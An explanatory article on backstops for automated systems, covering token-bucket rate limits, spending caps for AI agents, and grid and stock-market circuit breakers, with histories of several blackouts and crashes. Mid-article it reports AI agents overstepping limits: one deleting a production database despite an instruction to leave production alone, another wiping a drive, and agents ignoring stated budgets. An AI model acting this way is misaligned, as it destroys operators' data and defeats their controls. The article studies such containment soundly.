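# Circuit breakers, rate limits and trading halts as backstops for automated systems

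## What a backstop does and how much harm it lets through

A backstop is a second limit on an automated system that bounds the harm when the main check wrongly lets something through. Electrical circuit breakers are the familiar example. Stock exchanges halt trading after steep price falls, payment companies limit how many requests a customer's software can send each second, and developers now put spending limits on AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions such as making payments or changing files. These limits are deliberately crude. They slow or stop the system when a simple measurement, such as a current, a price, a count or a sum of money, crosses a threshold, without judging whether a particular action was right.

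An online shop might use a program to approve refunds. The managers want it to repay customers who have returned goods, up to $50 at a time, and those permitted actions, targets and amounts are the program's scope. The gate is the primary check that decides whether each refund may go out. Here it is software that compares each request with the order records, but elsewhere it might be a clerk, a fixed rule or a trained classifier. A miss, or false negative, is a refund that the gate approves although the shop owed nothing. The backstop is a separate rule that limits the program's payouts to $2,000 a day, whatever the gate has approved. It applies to valid and invalid refunds alike. If the order records become corrupted on Monday morning and the gate starts to approve everything, the shop loses no more than $2,000 that day.

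Power engineers have long called this arrangement *backup protection*. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines it in a 1995 entry as protection meant to operate when other protection has failed to clear a fault, or to detect an abnormal condition, in the required time. A note on American usage adds that backup protection works independently of specified devices in the main protection. Backup protection is by definition slower than the main protection, according to the *Distribution Automation Handbook* from ABB, an electrical equipment maker. Some harm therefore gets through even when the backup works perfectly, and how much depends on the kind of limit.

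### Limits on duration, pace and total

Electropedia's *circuit-breaker* (1984) describes an electrical circuit breaker as a mechanical switch that carries current in normal conditions and can break it in specified abnormal ones, such as a short circuit. IEEE's *Circuit breakers* explains that a breaker can be reset and used again, whereas a fuse destroys itself when it breaks the current. Other fields have borrowed the word for any device or rule that stops activity once a measured quantity crosses a threshold, and keeps it stopped until a reset. The shop might have a breaker that stops all refunds once ten have gone to the same bank account. A breaker limits a fault's duration by stopping it once the quantity crosses the threshold, but it puts no direct limit on the damage done before then. A trading halt is a circuit breaker for a market or a single security, usually triggered by a price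 move.

A rate limit caps how many actions, or how much of something, can pass per unit of time. It spreads a fault's effects over a longer period so that a person has time to notice, but it never ends the fault on its own.

A cap is a ceiling on a running total, such as money spent or positions held, and it works even if nobody notices a problem. In its documentation for a payment service for AI agents, AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, gives the example of a session with a maximum spend of $100 and an expiry time of 60 minutes. A cap that resets at a fixed time can let through twice its limit in a short period. If the shop's $2,000 limit resets at midnight, the program can pay out $2,000 at 11:50 pm and another $2,000 twenty minutes later. A rolling window prevents this because earlier payments still count after midnight. MetaMask's *Outflow policy*, for a digital wallet that AI agents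 can use, counts the value leaving the wallet over a rolling 24 hours and triggers a second authentication step when a payment would exceed the limit.

Designers often combine these devices. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for AI agents that repair computer clusters, gives each agent a budget for spending and another for changes per time window. It adds a circuit breaker that opens when the agent has repeatedly failed to repair the same object, when the agent has run into repeated refusals, or when a change does not improve the reading that prompted it. A human then takes over the incident. The main target is the runaway loop, which the paper considers the likeliest harm in practice because it needs no attacker. ("Circuit breakers" is also the name that Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, gave to a training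 method that alters a language model's internal representations to interrupt harmful outputs, which is not a backstop in this sense.)

Even a simple cap can substantially reduce costs. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) tested language models that placed orders along a supply chain. An agent that ran out of stock was prone to order far too much, which passed inflated demand up the chain to its suppliers. When the researchers gave each agent a fixed budget that its orders could not exceed, total costs fell by 25% with GPT-5 mini, 39% with GPT-4o mini and 41% with Llama 4 Maverick. With Llama 4 Maverick, variation between runs also fell, from 46% to 37%. The budget helped because the costly errors were large orders, which it limited, but it did not improve the agents' forecasts. It would not have helped an agent that ordered too little.

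### The token bucket and the harm bound

A rate limit needs some rule for bursts. Two refunds a minute sounds simple enough, but customers do not write in at 30-second intervals, and a compulsory gap between refunds would hold up the second of two people who happened to write at once. The usual solution is the token bucket, which Peter Dordal's textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* sets out for network traffic. Picture a bucket that holds at most b tokens, where b is the burst size. Tokens drip in at a steady refill rate, r, and once the bucket is full any further tokens spill over and disappear. Each action costs one token. If the bucket holds a token, the software removes it and lets the action go ahead. If not, the action has to wait, or the software rejects it. (Networks have another option, which is to mark the excess traffic and send it anyway. That is no use in a backstop.)

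Dordal gives the example of a bucket that holds up to four tokens and gains one every three milliseconds. Packets of data arrive every millisecond, and each needs one token to pass. The bucket starts full. After the first packet it holds 3 tokens, and after the next four it holds 2⅓, 1⅔, 1 and ⅓. When the sixth packet arrives, the bucket holds only ⅔ of a token, so the packet doesn't pass. Five packets therefore pass at full speed before the limit takes effect, and after that the flow can average no more than one packet every three milliseconds.

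Production systems use much larger numbers. In *Scaling your API with rate limiters*, Paul Tarjan, an engineer at the payments company Stripe, described its token buckets. Tarjan's example code (2017) sets a refill rate of 100 requests a second and a capacity of 500. With those settings, a runaway script could send 500 requests at once and 6,500 in its first minute.

That last figure comes from a general rule, and deriving it takes no more than a count of tokens. At the start the bucket holds at most b. Over a time T, at most rT more drip in. The program cannot spend a token that never existed, so at most b + rT actions go through. (Dordal proves the equivalent for a continuous flow of bits by showing that the tokens in the bucket, plus the bits sent, minus rT, always add up to b as long as the sender is running ahead of the refill rate.) If no single action can do more than h of harm, and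 if harms simply add up, then

harm ≤ h × (b + rT)

where T is the time from the start of the fault until someone stops the system.

Suppose the refund program has a bucket with b = 10 and r = 2 a minute, the gate fails completely, and a manager takes 30 minutes to find out and switch the program off. The bucket lets through at most 10 + 2 × 30 = 70 refunds, so at $50 each the shop loses at most $3,500. Without a limit, a program that pays ten refunds a second would make 18,000 payments in that half-hour and cost the shop $900,000.

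The first $500 of the $3,500 can be paid out at once, before any manager could stop it. The rest depends on T, which includes the time it takes for somebody to notice, to reach someone with the authority to stop the program, and for the stop to take effect. If the gate fails overnight and T is eight hours, the same bucket allows 970 refunds, or $48,500. Requiring every refund to also take a token from a second bucket, larger but much slower to refill, would reduce this loss. Dordal describes this pairing for networks, where the small bucket limits the peak rate and the large one limits the long-run average. With a second bucket of 30 tokens that gains six an hour, eight unattended hours release at most 30 + 48 = 78 refunds.

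| Limit on the refund program | Largest loss in 30 minutes | Largest loss in 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None (ten refunds a second) | $900,000 | $14,400,000 |
| One bucket: b = 10, r = 2 a minute | $3,500 | $48,500 |
| The same, plus a slow bucket: b = 30, r = 6 an hour | $1,650 | $3,900 |
| Cap of $2,000 in any 24 hours | $2,000 | $2,000 |

Over the longer period the cap looks best, but it can also block legitimate refunds. On a busy day when every request is legitimate and each refund is $50, the forty-first customer gets no refund until a person steps in.

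Spending on a language model can also exceed its cap. *Agent Contracts* (2026) points out that the cost of a call is known only after the call ends, so a call that starts just under the cap can finish above it. The paper therefore classes cost caps as approximate and uses a maximum length for each call to limit the excess. Limits on the number of calls do not have this problem, because the software can count a call before making it.

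Running several copies of a program multiplies the bound on harm. Dordal notes that N flows which each satisfy a bucket of size b and rate r together satisfy only a bucket of size Nb and rate Nr. Twenty copies of the refund program, each with its own bucket, could therefore lose $70,000 in half an hour. They would lose that much only if all twenty went wrong together, which is plausible. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, argue that agents built on the same underlying model are likely to err together, since one vendor update can shift the behaviour of all of them. They want a ceiling for the group as well as one for each agent.

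The bound can never fall below h, the worst harm one action can do, because a limit that lets the system do any work must let through at least one action. If one action can destroy everything, the bound is total loss whatever the values of b, r and T, and the formula is useless. *Bounded Loops* (2026) cites a case from July 2025 in which an AI agent deleted a production database, which holds a business's live data, after acknowledging an instruction to leave production alone. In another case, an agent that was clearing a project's cache removed an entire drive. A rate limit of one deletion a day would have allowed both.

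The bound therefore needs a separate limit on the size of a single action. For agents that authorise refunds or adjust credit limits, Aldridge and Krawciw propose a fixed ceiling above which the action goes to a human approver, and a rolling ceiling on the total, because many small payments can add up to a large loss. The ceiling on each action applies however confident the agent is. They argue that an agent can be confident and wrong, for instance when it interprets an ambiguous message as authorisation for something the customer did not intend. The ceiling's reliability also depends on which software enforces it. If the shop's gate enforces the $50 limit on refunds, a failure of the gate also removes that limit, and h becomes the most the bank will transfer in a single payment.

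### When both checks miss

The harm bound assumes that the backstop works. It may not, and what matters then is how often it fails on the very actions that the gate has let through. Writing P for probability,

P(both miss) = P(gate misses) × P(backstop misses, given that the gate missed)

The last term is the conditional miss rate: how often the backstop misses, counted only over the cases the gate has already missed.

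Suppose the shop tests its defences with 1,000 fraudulent requests. The gate misses 10% of them, so 100 get past. The shop's backstop is a rule that blocks payment to any account with a suspicious history, and it misses 5% of all 1,000 requests. If the two checks fail independently, the rule also misses 5% of the 100 that got past the gate, so five fraudulent refunds go out and the joint miss rate is 0.5%. But if the rule misses 50% of those 100 (its conditional miss rate), 50 refunds go out and the joint miss rate is 5%. The shop then loses ten times as much, even though each check has the same miss rate as before when tested alone.

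Fifty per cent is the worst these figures allow. A backstop that misses 5% of 1,000 requests misses fifty. In this case the gate misses all fifty too, so the two checks together do no better than the backstop alone.

Independence between checks is hard to achieve, partly because the requests that get past the first check tend to be the difficult ones, such as a fraud with a real order number and a clean bank account. Two checks may also rely on the same database, power supply or maintenance crew. When one shared cause disables both, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Silbermann (2014), in *Comprehensive Backup Protection For Electrical Networks*, finds that buying the second check from another supplier is only partly effective for the relays that protect power lines. If the backup uses the same principles as the main protection, both devices face the same conditions and respond in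 the same way, even if different companies made them. The paired breakers of the Salem nuclear plant and an experiment with 27 separately written programs provide some evidence of how far such dependence goes in practice.

A cap on total payments avoids much of this because it doesn't use the order records or the customer's story. But because it checks only the total, it can miss small thefts. A thief who takes one $50 refund a day will never come near a $2,000 limit, so the cap's conditional miss rate against that thief is 100%.

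The conditional rate is also hard to measure. Testing on a random sample of bad requests gives the 5% figure, but the shop needs the figure for bad requests that its gate let through, and a good gate lets through few of those to test on.

### Tripping, resetting and breaking

A backstop's trip signal is the quantity it measures to decide when to act. For the shop this could be refunds per hour or money paid out since midnight. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests signals for populations of AI agents that trade with one another, including a rapid rise in transaction frequency and one group of agents monopolising a resource. It proposes tiered responses, from a rate limit on particular fast-moving agents up to a pause of all non-essential activity. These proposals are untested, and the hard part is choosing the thresholds.

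Raising a breaker's threshold makes it less likely to stop legitimate business but lets more harm through before it trips. Aldridge and Krawciw illustrate this with a synthetic example of fraud screening, where an alarm goes off when a monitored statistic moves too far from its validated level. A multiplier, k, sets the allowed distance. At k = 3, the monitor took an average of 18 batches of 1,000 transactions to detect that the screening had gone wrong, with false alarms below 0.5%. At k = 4 it took 35 batches, and at k = 5 it missed one case in five. For a breaker that stops the system by itself, detection delay is most of T, so moving from k = 3 to k = 4 nearly doubles the rT part of the harm bound.

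Power engineers have names for both kinds of error. Electropedia's *failure to operate of protection* (1995) means that the protection should have operated but did not. Its *unwanted operation of protection* (1995) means that the protection operated when there was no fault, or for a fault that device should not have responded to. The American term "false tripping" also covers trips caused by human error or by a failure in secondary equipment, according to Electropedia's *non-power system fault tripping* (1995). False trips do harm too. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that circuit breakers which halt runaway text generation sacrifice task completion to keep a service available, and that budgets for AI agents need careful tuning.

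Stripe first ran each new limiter in the background, without blocking anything, to see what traffic it would have stopped. Tarjan also recommends a kill switch in case a limiter trips wrongly. This is sensible for a payments company, but someone could also use the switch to turn off a limiter that has tripped correctly.

After a breaker trips, it can be reset by hand or automatically. A US workplace safety rule, in the text that FindLaw reproduces, forbids anyone to re-energise a tripped circuit by hand until someone has determined that this is safe, and it prohibits repeated manual reclosing. The rule waives the examination only where the design of the circuit shows that an overload, and not a fault, caused the trip. Many power lines, however, have reclosers, which restore the current automatically after a preset time. OSHA's *Electric Power Generation, Transmission, and Distribution eTool*,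 from the US workplace safety agency, explains that crews must in some conditions disable reclosers before working on a live line, because one that resets mid-job can burn or shock the people there. Automatic resetting also affects how much harm a breaker lets through. A breaker that stops the shop's program after ten refunds and lets it start again an hour later is in effect a rate limit, which permits roughly ten bad refunds an hour until someone looks.

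A safeguard can also break, and it then either blocks everything (fails closed) or lets everything through (fails open). Tarjan advises that Stripe's rate limiters fail open, so that requests still go through if the limiter's code has a bug or the database that stores its token counts goes down. Those limiters are there to keep the service available, and one that blocked every customer would cause the outage it is meant to prevent. For the refund program, the shop would want the cap to fail closed, because the cap protects money and customers can wait a few hours for a refund.

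Some limits fail open unintentionally because nothing enforces them. One common method is to state the remaining budget in an AI agent's instructions, which *Agent Contracts* classes as best-effort because the agent may ignore or exceed the figure. Enforcement outside the agent is more reliable, and AWS says it enforces its payment limits this way, at the infrastructure level, according to TechInformed's *AWS lets AI agents pay through Stripe and Coinbase*. Yet a limit in ordinary code can also go unenforced. *Bounded Loops* reports one such limit in its own software, found after the paper's results about that software had been proved. Everything an operator could inspect was correct, but the enforcement was missing. The paper concludes that the only way to expose the defect would have been to ask which test fails if someone deletes the enforcement.

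## Power grids: circuit breakers and the backup relay that started the 1965 blackout

Thomas Edison described an early circuit breaker in a patent application in 1879, but his commercial lighting systems used fuses, short pieces of metal that melt when too much current passes. A householder replacing a fuse could fit a thicker piece that let more current through. Small breakers that people could reset by hand arrived in the 1920s. In 1924, the electrical company Brown, Boveri & Cie patented one invented by the engineer Hugo Stotz, and household breakers still resemble it.

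A household breaker usually contains two tripping mechanisms. In a modest overload, the current heats a strip of two bonded metals, which bends and eventually releases a latch. In a short circuit, where the current is many times normal, a magnetic coil releases the latch almost at once. Both mechanisms respond to the current regardless of its cause, whether that is too many heaters on one circuit or a nail through a cable. This works because the current itself overheats the wire, so designers don't have to list every possible fault in advance.

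The Federal Power Commission (1965), then the US regulator of interstate electricity, explained in its report on that year's blackout how relays and circuit breakers protect high-voltage lines. A relay continuously measures electrical quantities on the line and signals the circuit breaker to open when they indicate trouble. Breakers rarely fail to open, but the consequences are severe when one does, so utilities add backup relays that detect the failure and open other breakers.

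### Two breakers in series

The backup's extra delay must not be so long that the fault does serious damage. Engineers often manage this with inverse-time tripping, in which a larger current produces a shorter delay. The International Electrotechnical Commission's "standard inverse" curve gives the delay in seconds as

t = TMS × 0.14 / ((I/Is)^0.02 − 1)

where I is the current, Is is the set current above which the relay starts timing, and TMS is the time multiplier setting, which stretches or shrinks the whole curve. As I falls towards Is, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the delay grows without limit. The relay therefore never trips on a current at or below Is.

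Suppose two breakers stand in series on a line that feeds a factory. The one nearer the factory has a TMS of 0.1, the one farther upstream has a TMS of 0.2, and both have the same set current. A short circuit at the factory draws ten times the set current through both breakers. Since 10^0.02 is about 1.0471, the fraction is 0.14 / 0.0471, or about 2.97. The nearer breaker receives its signal after 0.30 seconds, and the farther one would receive its own after 0.59 seconds.

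| Current, as a multiple of the set current | Nearer breaker (TMS 0.1) | Farther breaker (TMS 0.2) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 7.3 s | 14.7 s | 7.3 s |
| 2 | 1.0 s | 2.0 s | 1.0 s |
| 10 | 0.30 s | 0.59 s | 0.30 s |
| 20 | 0.23 s | 0.45 s | 0.23 s |

Normally the nearer breaker opens, the current stops, and the farther relay resets without tripping, so only the factory loses power. But breakers can fail, and two at the Salem nuclear plant failed together. If the nearer breaker sticks, the farther one clears the fault about 0.3 seconds later. The heat in the wire is proportional to the duration times the square of the current, so this delay doubles the heating. Opening the farther breaker also cuts off every customer between the two.

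The gap has to cover the nearer breaker's opening time plus any timing errors in the relays. As the table shows, it is narrowest for the largest faults. A higher TMS on the farther breaker would widen the gap, but faults would last longer whenever the backup was needed. Engineers choose these settings for the currents they expect, and those currents change as a network grows.

### The blackout of 9 November 1965

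In 1951 Ontario Hydro, the province's electricity utility, installed backup relays on the five 230-kilovolt lines that carried power north towards Toronto from its Sir Adam Beck No. 2 hydroelectric plant on the Niagara River. In 1956 a breaker failed to open during a fault on one of these lines, Beck lost all its generation, and the power went out in Ontario and north-western New York. After reviewing its backup protection, Ontario Hydro modified the relays in January 1963 to cover more kinds of failure. They would now also disconnect a line if a fault lay beyond the next switching point and a breaker had stuck at Burlington, down the line.

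To detect faults that far away, the relays needed a sensitive setting. Ontario Hydro chose about 375 megawatts (MW), considerably less than each line could carry. The setting caused no trouble in 1963, when the lines carried much less power. But by the autumn of 1965, emergency outages at a new steam plant had forced Ontario to import more power from the United States, and demand was rising towards its winter peak. The average flow on one line reached 356 MW, only 5% below the setting. Ontario Hydro officials told the Federal Power Commission that the system's operators did not know the relay would trip at 375 MW.

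At 5:16:11 pm an ordinary fluctuation raised the flow to the relay's threshold, and the relay disconnected a healthy line. Its power shifted to the other four. When five lines share a load equally, losing one adds 25% to each of the others, far more than the margin allowed. All four exceeded their relay settings, and the last tripped less than 2.7 seconds after the first.

About 1,500 MW that had been serving the Toronto area reversed direction and surged into New York State, where the lines were already carrying about 1,800 MW south and east from Niagara. Half a second after the last Beck line tripped, a connection between New York and Ontario opened at Massena. At 0.9 seconds, the two main 345-kilovolt lines between Rochester and Syracuse opened. Within four seconds after the first relay operated, the region had split into four isolated parts, except for Maine and some of New Hampshire,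 which kept their power.

The area around Niagara had too much generation. Its generators sped up, and automatic governors shut down the steam plants before the excess speed could damage their turbine blades. New York City and New England had too little generation. Their plants had about 1,650 MW in reserve, more than the shortfall of roughly 1,100 MW, but steam plants need time to burn more fuel and raise more steam. The operator at Consolidated Edison, New York City's utility, had full authority to cut off some districts or disconnect from neighbouring systems. No standing instruction specified how low the frequency should fall before the operator did so, and the operator made no immediate, clear-cut decision. The Commission thought that cutting off some districts in time might have saved the rest of the city. Most of southern New York and lower New England was dark about 12 minutes after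 the first trip. The blackout affected about 30 million people, some of them for more than half a day.

Investigators took until 15 November to find the origin. The relay had operated exactly at its setting, so it left none of the visible damage that a short circuit or an exploded transformer leaves.

The threshold had become outdated. A flow of 375 MW was a reasonable sign of a distant fault while ordinary flows stayed far below that level, but two years later a line also carried that much on a busy November evening. A household breaker responds to current that would burn the wire, whereas Ontario Hydro's relay responded to an indirect sign of trouble, at a level the line could easily withstand. The relay was accurate only if normal demand kept flows well below the threshold, so somebody had to keep checking that it did. The modification that made the relay so sensitive was a response to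 an earlier blackout.

The relay started the blackout, but the Commission blamed its spread on weak coordination between the region's utilities and concluded that the spread was not inevitable. In January 1964 the Tennessee Valley Authority suddenly lost a plant generating 1,250 MW, but its well-connected neighbours made up the difference, and only a small amount of industrial load was interrupted. A smaller loss did more damage on a weaker network in January 1965, when a loose connection in a protective relay circuit at the Fort Randall plant in South Dakota removed 240 MW of generation and led to an outage for about two million customers in six states.

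### How a backup relay tripped the Sammis-Star line in 2003

After 1965, utilities founded the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to coordinate grid reliability. Backup relays still contributed to the region's next great blackout, on 14 August 2003. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004) traces it to northern Ohio, where three 345-kilovolt lines failed after touching trees. The alarm software at FirstEnergy, the local utility, had also failed, and its operators did not realise how serious the situation was. Each lost line pushed more power onto the remaining lines. By 4:05 pm the Sammis-Star line was carrying more than 120% of its rated load.

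Impedance relays protected these lines. Each relay divides the voltage by the current to get an apparent impedance, Z = V/I. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so Z falls sharply. Z is lower when the fault is nearer, so one relay can cover three zones. Zone 1 covers 80% of the line and trips without delay. Zone 2 reaches slightly past the far end and trips after a short delay. Zone 3 reaches well beyond the line and trips after a longer delay, as a backup in case a relay or breaker elsewhere fails.

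Because zone 3 has to respond to distant faults, it trips at a higher impedance than the other zones, and a heavy load on a weak system can produce a reading similar to that of a distant fault. Modelling by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force put the voltage at the Star end at 90.8% of normal and the current at 120% of the line's rating. Dividing 0.908 by 1.2 gives an apparent impedance about 24% below its value at rated load and normal voltage. At 4:05:57 the zone 3 relay tripped the line although there was no fault, and the Task Force found that it had operated as designed.

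After this turning point, more lines tripped on zone 3 relays over the next few minutes, which accelerated the failure and left operators less time to intervene. By 4:13 more than 508 generating units had shut down, and tens of millions of people had no power. The Task Force found that disconnecting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis-Star tripped could have averted the blackout. But some of the later line trips helped by separating healthy areas from the unstable part of the grid. Most of New England kept its power because it had enough generation and disconnected some customers automatically.

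NERC later wrote a relay loadability standard, PRC-023, which US regulators approved in 2010. It requires owners to set relays so that they still detect faults but do not trip on loads that a line can carry while operators respond. Under one of its main options, a relay must not trip at or below 150% of the line's highest seasonal rating for about four hours of loading, even if the voltage falls to 85% of normal. The impedance at that limit is 0.85/1.5, or about 57% of the value at full rated load. Sammis-Star was at about 76% when it tripped. By this rough calculation, which ignores the timing difference between the voltage and current waves, a relay that met the standard would have left the line in service. FirstEnergy would still have had to reduce the load before the line overheated.

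The standard makes the threshold depend on the line's rating, and ratings can also be wrong or out of date. In 2003 FirstEnergy gave the Sammis-Star line an emergency rating of 1,310 megavolt-amperes. The neighbouring utility and the regional coordinators used 1,076, and the Task Force could not determine when or why the ratings had diverged.

### Protective disconnections in Spain and Portugal in 2025

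High voltage, rather than heavy load, caused the blackout that cut power to mainland Spain and Portugal at 12:33 pm on 28 April 2025. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes it as the first overvoltage blackout in the European power system. Excess voltage can damage equipment, so power plants have relays that disconnect them when the voltage rises too far. But many of the plants were helping to hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without doing useful work, so each one that disconnected raised the voltage for the others.

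The first of three large trips came at 12:32:57, when overvoltage protection disconnected a transformer near Granada that was delivering 355 MW. Modern Power Systems reports that the voltage on the transformer's 400-kilovolt side was 417.9 kilovolts, within the normal European limit of 420. The relay had responded to the voltage on the other side, in the 220-kilovolt network. About 20 seconds later, solar plants near Badajoz delivering 727 MW disconnected, and another 928 MW disconnected across five provinces in the next two seconds. At 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe.

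ENTSO-E found that many protection settings in Spain diverged from the applicable requirements or did not suit the system's needs. Some plants had thresholds below the legal voltage limits, and some tripped instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports at least ten trips that broke the requirements. Even with correct settings, the margin between a permitted voltage and a permitted disconnection was at most 5 kilovolts. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, while the rules required plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age.

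These relays' share of the blame is less clear than in 1965. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, called for a review of overvoltage settings to prevent further "incorrect disconnections", but it also had an interest in drawing attention to equipment that other companies owned. The expert panel gave more weight to voltage control. Most renewable plants did not adjust their reactive power in response to voltage, some conventional plants absorbed less than they should have, and operators had to manually switch the reactors that could have lowered the voltage. Better control might have kept the voltage below the relays' thresholds.

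Both countries also had automatic schemes that disconnected customers when generation fell short, triggered mainly by falling frequency. The schemes activated as designed but failed because the problem was high voltage, and disconnecting customers tends to raise voltage further by leaving lines more lightly loaded. The panel recommended that defence plans also respond to rapid voltage changes. Power Magazine reports that the panel also asked grid operators to verify protection settings and investigate every unexpected generator trip during normal operation, so that they can find a bad threshold while the grid can still absorb the mistake.

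## Stock markets: trading halts since the 1987 crash

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6%. It had lost almost a third of its value in four trading days, and US shares as a whole had lost about $1 trillion. President Ronald Reagan appointed the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms to find out why. Its 1988 report, known as the Brady report after the chairman, Nicholas Brady, led US exchanges to adopt the first market-wide trading halts.

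Bad trade figures and a proposed tax law started the decline, but much of the selling that followed was mechanical. Some large investors used portfolio insurance, a strategy that limits losses by selling more as prices fall, at whatever price is available. They sold shares and stock index futures, contracts whose value follows an index such as the S&P 500. On 19 October three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares, and three sold futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion. Other institutions expected these sales and sold too, and their selling pushed prices down and set off more insurance selling.

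The Brady report concluded that shares, futures and options had become one market, although separate bodies ran and regulated them. Arbitrage traders normally kept prices in line by buying whichever was cheaper and selling the other. When the New York Stock Exchange's automated order system clogged, they could no longer do this. Without their buying, futures fell below share prices, and the gap put more pressure on shares. By 20 October some clearing houses, which collect money from losing traders and pay it to the winners, were late with payments, and rumours spread that some might fail.

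Trading had stopped repeatedly during the crash without any plan, as exchanges suspended individual stocks, communication systems jammed and some dealers barely responded. The report called these stoppages the "circuit breakers of chaos and system failure" and argued that coordinated halts, with rules fixed in advance, would do less damage. A pause would give firms time to settle up and check who was solvent, and it would let buyers learn of large unfilled sell orders and step in. Known limits might also weaken investors' belief that they could always sell huge amounts quickly, as portfolio insurance assumed. The report acknowledged that a halt could trap investors who wanted to get out.

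The agencies that approved the first trading-halt rules said they were not trying to prevent markets from reaching new price levels, according to *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997*, a 1998 staff study by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. By that standard, a halt can succeed even if prices keep falling afterwards, as long as trading is orderly.

### Point thresholds and the halt of 27 October 1997

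The October 1988 rules stopped trading for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points (then about 12%) from the previous day's close, and for two hours if it fell 400 points (about 19%). Robert Kirby, a member of the Brady task force, thought a halt at 250 points would come far too late. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Circuit Breaker’ Proposed to Limit Markets’ Volatility* reports that he would have preferred something like a 15-minute halt at 100 points, so that pauses became routine. But Gould (1988) warned in testimony in June 1988 that narrow limits and frequent shutdowns would themselves disrupt the market.

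Because the limits were set in points, they soon shrank in percentage terms as share prices rose. The regulators who proposed them had expected quarterly reviews to keep the triggers near 12% and 20%, according to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998). But the exchanges didn't change the point values for more than eight years, and by July 1996 a fall of 250 points was only 4.5%. In early 1997 the exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points, or roughly 5.4% and 8.5%, but the market then rose again, which lowered those percentages.

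On 27 October 1997, amid financial turmoil in Asia, the Dow reached the 350-point trigger at 2:36 pm. It had fallen only 4.54%, a decline it had reached on 11 earlier days since 1945. Trading stopped for 30 minutes, resumed at 3:06, and reached the 550-point trigger at 3:30. The second trigger required a one-hour halt, which ended the session half an hour early. The next morning prices fell a little further, then rallied, and the Dow closed up 4.71%.

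SEC staff interviewed traders at twelve of the most active brokers and three mutual fund groups. All the firms said the 350-point trigger was too low. Most had no cash or computer problems that needed a pause, and their traders waited out the halt. Half of the S&P 500 stocks on the New York Stock Exchange reopened within two minutes of the halt's end, compared with six minutes at the opening on one ordinary day. The early close was potentially more harmful, because on a day when many options expired it could have left firms with severe losses on positions they had no chance to adjust.

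In April 1998 the exchanges switched the halt thresholds from points to percentages of the Dow, which they recalculated every quarter. The table shows the rule and its later revisions, using figures from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by US exchanges and trading firms.

| Approved | Fall that triggers a halt | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Dow: 250 or 400 points (12% or 19%) | 1 or 2 hours |
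| 1996 | Dow: 250 or 400 points (by then 4.5% or 7%) | 30 minutes or 1 hour |
| 1997 | Dow: 350 or 550 points (5.4% or 8.5%) | 30 minutes or 1 hour |
| 1998 | Dow: 10%, 20% or 30% | 1 hour, 2 hours or the rest of the day; different rules in the afternoon |
| 2012 | S&P 500: 7%, 13% or 20% | 15 minutes, 15 minutes or the rest of the day; no 7% or 13% halt from 3:25 pm |

### The crash of 6 May 2010

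In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow dropped about 9% between 2:32 and 2:45 pm and then recovered within minutes. The fall did not reach the 10% trigger, and even a slightly larger one would not have stopped trading, because the 1998 rules allowed no 10% halt after 2:30 pm.

The official investigation drew attention to one very large automated order, a mutual fund company's program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. Varma (2010), in *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, notes that the program's target was 9% of trading volume. Such a program sells faster when other people trade more, and the investigators concluded that it can cause extreme price moves if it ignores the price. Varma thought their report offered few convincing explanations. The order was not the only source of selling pressure. In those 13 minutes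 the program sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion, while all the investors classed as fundamental sellers sold a net total of more than 80,000. Fundamental buyers took only about 50,000, according to the extract in Mother Jones' *What caused flash crash* (2010).

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard in the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's (CME) software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. It was set off when stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level, would have gone through at prices outside a permitted range (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). One such sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades could take place. Selling pressure eased, buyers appeared, and prices steadied when trading resumed at 2:45:33.

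The pause coincided with the E-mini's lowest price of the day, which makes it the best-known success of a very short halt. It is a single case, and nobody can tell how soon buyers would have returned without the pause. The pause also did not stop the program that had been selling. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program continued until 2:51, when the market was already rising.

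The futures pause also did not help individual shares, where buyers had begun to disappear at about the same time. For about 86% of securities, the day's low was less than 10% below the 2:40 price. The other 14% fell further, and some traded at one cent. An index is an average, so particular stocks can collapse without triggering a market-wide halt.

### Price bands for single stocks

Regulators responded by lowering the market-wide thresholds to 7%, 13% and 20%, measuring them against the broader S&P 500, and letting the two lower thresholds apply until 3:25 pm. They also introduced halts for single stocks, which they later replaced with a system called Limit Up-Limit Down.

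Limit Up-Limit Down sets a band around a stock's average price over the previous five minutes, commonly 5% either side for large companies and 10% for smaller ones. If a large company's shares have averaged $100, nobody can trade them below $95 or above $105. If quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the stock's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes and then holds an auction to find a new price. The bands block sudden jumps, such as a trade at one cent, but they move with the average, so a stock can still lose half its value in a day if it falls gradually.

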